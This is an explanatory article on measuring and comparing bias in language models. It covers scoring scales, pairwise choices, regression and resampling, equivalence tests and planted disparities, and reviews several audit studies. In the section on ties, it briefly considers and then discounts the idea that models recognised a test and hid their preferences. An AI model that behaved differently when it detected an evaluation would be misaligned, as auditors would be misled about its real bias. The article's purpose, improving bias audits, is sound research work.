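Even a scale that fits the data well can measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to the scores that 17 small language models gave 1,600 news summaries, and another to human scores for the same summaries. The language models' scores separated good summaries from bad ones more reliably than the human scores did (0.948 compared with 0.859, where the maximum is 1). But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 between the larger models and expert raters.

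A common scale built from models' scores alone can therefore reflect preferences that the models share. The Rasch equation also fit the scores for some criteria better than others. Cong and colleagues measured how far the language models' scores for each summary were from those the equation predicted, and split all the cases at the median deviation. About 75% of the factual consistency cases were in the half with larger deviations, compared with 35% of the coherence cases.

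### Choices instead of scores

An auditor can avoid numerical scales by asking the model to choose between two applicants. Severity has no effect, because a strict model and a lenient one both have to pick someone. Compression also matters less. Models E and F, which rank all applicants in the same order, would make the same choices. Counting how often each version of a résumé gets the higher score has similar advantages, except that a compressed scale produces more ties.

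Counting how often a model prefers X leaves out how strongly it prefers X. A model that always prefers X by a small margin gets the same result, 100%, as one that always prefers X by a wide margin. In the reward-model study, Eurus scored the female version higher in about 65% of pairs and InternLM2-7B in about 60%. These shares are comparable, but they don't show whether either model's preference is strong enough to outweigh a real difference in quality.

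A model's choice between two profiles can also depend on their order. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), an audit of hiring decisions, presented each pair ten times in one order and ten times in the other. This keeps a preference for the first position from favouring either group, but that preference can still hide bias. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing X over an otherwise identical Y are 0.5, plus h if X comes first and minus h if X comes second. With h at 0, the model chooses X 62% of the time. With h at 3, it chooses X 97% of the time when X comes first and 8% when X comes second. The average is 52%, so the model looks much fairer even though its underlying preference for X is unchanged.

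Converting each order's result to log-odds before averaging recovers the preference, since (3.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 0.5. This works only if position has the same effect on both groups and neither order gives a result of exactly 0% or 100%. The wording of the request also affects the scores. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9–32% of the reward models' decisions and reduced Skywork's preference for male versions from 1.012 to 0.440 in log-odds.

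### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it assumes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | A ladder of résumés that every model scores with every cue | Each rung means the same to every model | A model that gives the chosen qualification little weight looks extremely biased |
| Standard Rasch model | Many scores for shared or overlapping material | All models have the same slope and thresholds | A model that compresses its scores looks too fair |
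| Choices | Many pairs, each in both orders | Position affects both groups equally | A slight but constant preference looks as bad as a strong one |

The remedies can rank models E, F and G differently. Their gaps were 0.60, 0.18 and 0.60 points. Suppose a year of experience adds 0.60 points in E but only 0.18 in F and G, which compress differences in quality. After a severity correction, F still looks the fairest. On a ladder of experience, the gap is one year in both E and F, but 3.3 years in G. If the auditor asks the models to choose between otherwise identical applicants, and they choose without random variation, all three pick X every time and look equally biased.

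The auditor can detect the difference by combining the models' choices with the ladder. When Y has two more years of experience than X, models E and F choose Y, but G still chooses X. By adding to Y's experience until a model switches to Y, the auditor can measure the gap in years without using the model's numerical scores. The auditor can then test whether the procedure gives the right answer by inserting a difference of known size, called a planted disparity.

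## What must an audit do to show that one model is more biased than another?

Two measured gaps are almost never exactly equal, so an auditor has to show that the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. For models A and B from the first example, the quantity to test is

D = [s_B(X) − s_B(Y)] − [s_A(X) − s_A(Y)]

which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points. Both models must score the same material with the same cues. Neither model's baseline appears in the formula.

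Testing each model's gap against zero can lead to the mistake of concluding that two models differ because only one gap is significant. Bland and Altman described this mistake in comparisons between groups of patients. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 both rated job applications with Black names 0.04 standard deviations higher than identical ones with white names. The 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.10 for Claude and from 0.01 to 0.07 for Kimi, so only Kimi's gap is significant, although the two estimates are the same.

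D also has a sign, which can mislead if the models favour different groups. If one model favours X by 0.3 and the other favours Y by 0.3, D is 0.6, even though their biases are equal in size. When the models favour different groups, the auditor has to test whether the two signed gaps add up to zero to find out which model is more biased.

### The model-by-group test

A regression can estimate D along with everything else that affects the scores:

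score = β₀ + β₁B + β₂X + β₃(B × X) + résumé + name + error

Here B is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, and X is 1 for cue X and 0 for cue Y. The résumé and name terms account for strong or weak applicants and for names that a model happens to score highly.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Model A's average score with cue Y | 8.5 |
| β₁ | How much higher model B scores than A with cue Y | −2.7 |
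| β₂ | The gap in model A | 0.1 |
| β₃ | The gap in model B minus the gap in model A | 0.3 |

The model-by-group coefficient, β₃, measures the difference in bias between the models, and β₁ captures the difference in severity. The résumé and name terms should be allowed to differ between models, since a name that raises one model's scores may not affect the other's. Otherwise, the regression understates the uncertainty in β₃.

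If every model scores every résumé with both cues, an auditor can get the same estimate by calculating D for each résumé and averaging. Either way, D is in points, so compression and ceilings remain problems unless the auditor first puts the scores on a common scale.

### Resampling résumés and names

To get an interval for D from an audit of 200 résumés, an auditor can draw a random sample of 200 from them, allowing repeats and keeping all of each résumé's scores from both models together. The auditor then computes D for each of 2,000 such samples, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Keita and colleagues used 2,000 such samples for their intervals.

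Resampling individual answers instead would make the result look far too precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication, because a model's repeated answers to one item aren't independent. *GYROval* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose an auditor asks about 12 résumés 100 times each, and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is about 90, so the 1,200 answers contain roughly as much information as 13 independent ones.

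In the emergency dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues tested each call by comparing a model's repeated answers to its two versions. A significant result means that the model answers those two versions differently, but it provides little evidence about other calls.

If an audit uses only the name Greg to represent white men, higher scores for that name will look like a bias toward white men. An auditor should therefore use several names per group and resample the names too.

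What to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 200 résumés, only variation between runs matters, but a claim about similar résumés requires resampling the résumés too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to tests of accuracy. For a claim about kinds of model, such as open-weight ones, the models are also a sample. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

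### How certain is a ranking?

Ranking ten models means ordering all 45 pairs of them. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) replace each model's single rank with a range, based on which pairs the data can separate. If three of the ten models have clearly smaller gaps than model M and two have clearly larger ones, M ranks somewhere between fourth and eighth. The tests have to correct for the number of pairs, or some differences will look clear by chance.

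An audit can also sort models into a few grades. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, did this for 97 US employers that had received fictitious applications. With four grades, they limited the chance of misranking a random pair of employers to 5%, and the grades still explained nearly half the variation in the employers' racial gaps.

A model ranking that is reliable on one test may not hold on another. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected occupational gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

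The original models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six weaker ones. Some tests then gave more repeatable results, but agreement between tests on the weaker models alone was still only 0.11. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things. They could have missed weak agreement, since only a value above 0.23 would have been significant for the original models.

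### Equivalence tests

A gap that doesn't differ significantly from zero may be tiny, or the audit may be too small to detect it. An equivalence test separates these two cases. The auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and tests whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

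With a margin of 0.10, an interval from −0.02 to 0.06 shows that the gap is too small to matter, while an interval from −0.08 to 0.16 is inconclusive. An interval from 0.02 to 0.08 shows a real gap that is smaller than the margin, a common result in very large audits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that its own experiment had more than 11,000 trials, so even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant.

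To show that two models are about equally biased, the auditor has to apply the equivalence test to D, the difference between the two models' gaps. Testing each gap separately is not enough, because two gaps that are each within 0.10 of zero could still differ by almost 0.20. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used equivalence tests on all 28 pairs among eight models, with a preset margin of 5 percentage points and further checks at 3 and 7.

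An audit should set its margin according to the decision at stake, not the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin its data would support, but treats this only as a limit on the size of the effect. Where the limit is too wide to be useful, it calls the result inconclusive. *Relative Bias* (2025) bases its margin on how much the comparison models' bias scores vary, so the margin allows more bias in the model under test when those scores vary more.

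One audit can establish equivalence for some outcomes and not for others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models in 24 configurations, after a smaller study of four models. Every difference in pain ratings between patient groups was equivalent to zero within one point on a 0–10 scale. For opioid decisions, the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Answers differed far more between models than between patients. The same reference patient, a white man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's. That gap reflects how readily each configuration chooses the high dose in general and isn't evidence of bias.

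### An audit with planted disparities

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tests whether a surprising reversal reported in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In *FairFund-Bench*, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking people side by side.

The researchers took 12 nameless profiles for each domain and gave every profile the same 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests in all, including later extensions, to two models with public weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed.

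The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each domain and format. None of these 36 planned contrasts was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows the hiring results for Black compared with white applicants, with positive numbers favouring Black applicants.

| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
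| Rating, 1–5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |
| Ranking, with 12,000 more placements | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The researchers added the 12,000 placements after seeing that the first ranking estimate was too imprecise. Before adding them, they set equivalence margins equal to effects Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The limits on both hiring gaps, 0.084 points and 0.052 positions, fell within those margins.

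The rating result only just passed, and it shows that the gap is smaller than Lukk's but does not rule out a gap. The estimate was positive in four of the five models. In lending it was +0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The researchers acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants would fit these results.

Several of the other null results are inconclusive:

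- In lending and triage, the ranking test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed one of 0.067.
- The direct test for a reversal between rating and ranking in hiring gave +0.01 standard deviations, but its interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found.
- The ranking limit of 0.052 positions applies to Black applicants in hiring. The penalty of 0.067 in Lukk's study was for Asian applicants, and the audit didn't give them an equivalence test of their own.

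To check that the analysis could find a disparity, the researchers planted some of known size in the triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The recovered values follow the planted ones, but the two smallest, which are closest to the sizes in dispute, can't be distinguished from zero. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether the models detected what the names implied, which the researchers didn't measure. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, used a different check, which confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality.

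An audit that compares models should test its analysis by adding a known disparity to each model's results. If the auditor adds 0.2 to one model's gap and 0.4 to the other's, the measured difference between the gaps should change by 0.2.

### Ties and mismatched applications

The models tied the four applications every time when they were identical except for names associated with different races. They also tied every set in which the names all came from one group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, but they never tied applications that differed in quality. The ties may simply mean that the models gave otherwise identical applications the same rank, as the instructions allowed, rather than that they recognised a test and hid their preferences.

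The researchers also found a serious error in one of their own checks. When they reworded the hiring instructions to see whether the results would change, one comparison seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. This happened because the schedule that matched names with applications gave Black names weaker applications on average. Under the original wording, the applications paired with Black names averaged 2.96 and those paired with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. They also reassigned the names so that each application was paired equally often with Black and white names, and again found almost no gap (+0.01).

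The problem didn't show in the original interval, from −0.42 to −0.22. An audit's estimate can be precise and still be wrong if the groups have different applications.

The audit wasn't designed to rank the five models, and its results don't support a ranking. In hiring, the rating gaps ranged from −0.01 standard deviations for Gemini to +0.07 for GPT-5.6 Terra. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant for a pair chosen in advance but not for the most extreme of the ten possible pairs. Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers couldn't turn off. When they turned reasoning on for two other models, the combined rating gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, so Gemini's lower figure could come from having reasoning on.

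### FairFund-Bench

Lukk's study covers 14 models, more than the later audit, and uses 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests from 1 to 5, they scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When they ranked requests, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions below white ones. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 positions below, but the interval just included zero, and there was no clear gap for Black applicants. Only Asian applicants were significantly favoured in the ratings and significantly disfavoured in the rankings.

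Lukk's ranking instructions, unlike those of the later audit, had no option for ties. This might have forced models to invent an order, but it probably isn't the main explanation. The penalty for Asian applicants was 0.075 positions when the requests described different situations, even though models tried to tie them in only 0.06% of cases. The penalty was smaller, at 0.050 positions, when the requests were identical apart from the name.

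*The Audit Decides the Verdict* also reran Lukk's materials on its five models. The ranking penalty for Asian applicants was 0.064 positions, almost the same as Lukk's, and the rating advantage for Black applicants was 0.193 points. Both intervals included zero, so the rerun neither confirms nor refutes the original. The reversal may well exist for charity appeals, but the later audit gives good reason not to assume that it extends to hiring.

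Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among applicants. When requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When each request described a different situation, the gap was $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. This may be right, but both figures are averages of absolute gaps, which noise inflates. Equal splits add no noise to the first figure, but differences between situations add some to the second, so part of the increase could come from chance.

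To calculate the benchmark's overall bias score, Lukk divides every model's gap by the same number, the median of the models' standard deviations, so that a model can't look fairer just because its answers are erratic. But this doesn't correct for compression, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves the models in the same order as their raw gaps. The overall scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.08, and seven of the 14 models tied for the lowest.

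Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between formats in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. They asked models about men and women separately, then made them choose between the two. On one set of questions about who should receive a benefit, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no preference in its separate answers. When it had to choose, its preference for women was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare one model's choices with another's separate answers.

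### Too few wordings

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how often a small audit ranks models in the wrong order. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 stereotyped statements in 401 prompt templates that varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective, the tone and the wording. They then simulated audits with 200 answers per model and compared each audit's ranking with the ranking from all 360 templates that had usable answers.

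| How the 200 answers were spread | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| One template | 20.6% |
| 4 conditions | 12.1% |
| 9 conditions | 8.1% |
| 18 conditions | 5.5% |
| Random selection from all templates | 4.8% |

Eight models make 28 pairs. An audit with one template ordered almost six of those pairs wrong on average, while an audit of the same size with randomly selected templates got between one and two wrong. The correct order here is the one given by averaging over this set of templates, and another set might give a different order.

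Rewording the question changed the ranking of models less than changing the task did. Across five questions with the same meaning, models changed their answer to 17.1% of statements at least once. Four of the questions still ranked the models in nearly the same order as all five combined, while the fifth reversed four of the 28 pairs of models. Across four kinds of task, nine pairs reversed at least once, though only five of those reversals were clear enough to rule out chance. These results concern agreement with stereotypes, so the percentages may differ for small gaps in résumé scores.

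### Too few cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six cues that tell a model who its user is: names, explicit statements and earlier conversations, each in two versions. They tested seven older models and made 24 comparisons between groups for each cue, covering eight tasks and three traits (age, gender and race). Names in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) produced one significant difference, explicit statements by the user produced 20, and real human conversations produced nine.

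Yet the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Such a high correlation mostly shows that the models' answers depend on the question, so the cues could still produce different gaps. The counts are also only a rough guide, because the tests treated repeated answers to the same question as separate observations.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured the direction of the gaps over 14.8 million prompts. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models on health, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed an advantage for white users, with intervals that didn't overlap.

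In the same study, the shifts from the baseline for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 across prompts when the kind of cue was the same. When the kind of cue differed, the shifts for the same group correlated at about 0.66. The shifts therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. An auditor who tested one model with names and another with explicit statements could easily mistake a difference between cues for a difference between models.

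### What to report

With the following results, readers can check whether a ranking of models is justified.

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Raw scores for every model, item, name and cue | Comparing groups on different applications, or counting repeated answers as new evidence |
| Each model's baseline | Mistaking a difference in severity for bias, or not knowing which group's score moved |
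| Score range, and the share of scores at the top and bottom limits | Calling a model fair because its scores had no room to move |
| Signed gaps, with intervals for the difference between models | Counting a common shift as bias, or ranking models whose gaps the data can't separate |
| Noise floor | Counting random variation as bias |
| Recovery of planted disparities | Treating a failure to detect bias as proof that there is none |
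| Exact model version, settings and date | Applying a result to a model that behaves differently |
| Results on at least two scales | Presenting a ranking that depends on the choice of scale |

Model versions matter because even the direction of a gap can change between them, as it did between GPT-3.5 and many of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. The choice of measure also matters, since Keita and colleagues found that none of the models they tested had the smallest differences on every measure.

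This example applies the list to two made-up models that score the same résumés from 1 to 10. The auditor has recorded both versions, published the raw scores, and planted a disparity by giving every applicant with cue X an extra half-year of experience.

| Constructed example | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Score with cue X | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Score with cue Y | 6.7 | 8.4 |
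| Mean absolute shift | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Range of scores | 3 to 9 | 7 to 10 |
| Share of scores at 1 or 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Gap, with 95% interval | +0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | +0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) |
| Noise floor for the gap | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Rise in the gap from the planted disparity | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation across applicants | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Standardised gap | 0.2 | 0.6 |

M looks more than five times as biased as N by mean absolute shift. But most of M's shift is common to both groups, and the gap between the groups is smaller for M than for N. Both gaps are well above the noise floor, and few scores are at the limits of the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain much.

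N's gap is 0.10 points larger, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the audit hasn't shown that either model has the larger gap in points. It also hasn't shown that the gaps are equivalent, unless a difference of 0.23 points would be too small to matter.

N's gap is three times as large as M's relative to the spread of applicants' scores, and the interval for the difference of 0.4 runs from 0.19 to 0.61. N's gap is also larger when measured against the planted disparity. Half a year of experience is worth 0.20 points in M and 0.10 in N, so the gap equals about half a year of experience in M and a year and a half in N.

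An employer who invites the highest scorers has good reason to consider N more biased, but one who pays a fixed amount per point can't yet tell which model is more biased. Testing four times as many résumés and names would roughly halve the interval, which would be enough to tell the models apart if the difference stayed at 0.10.
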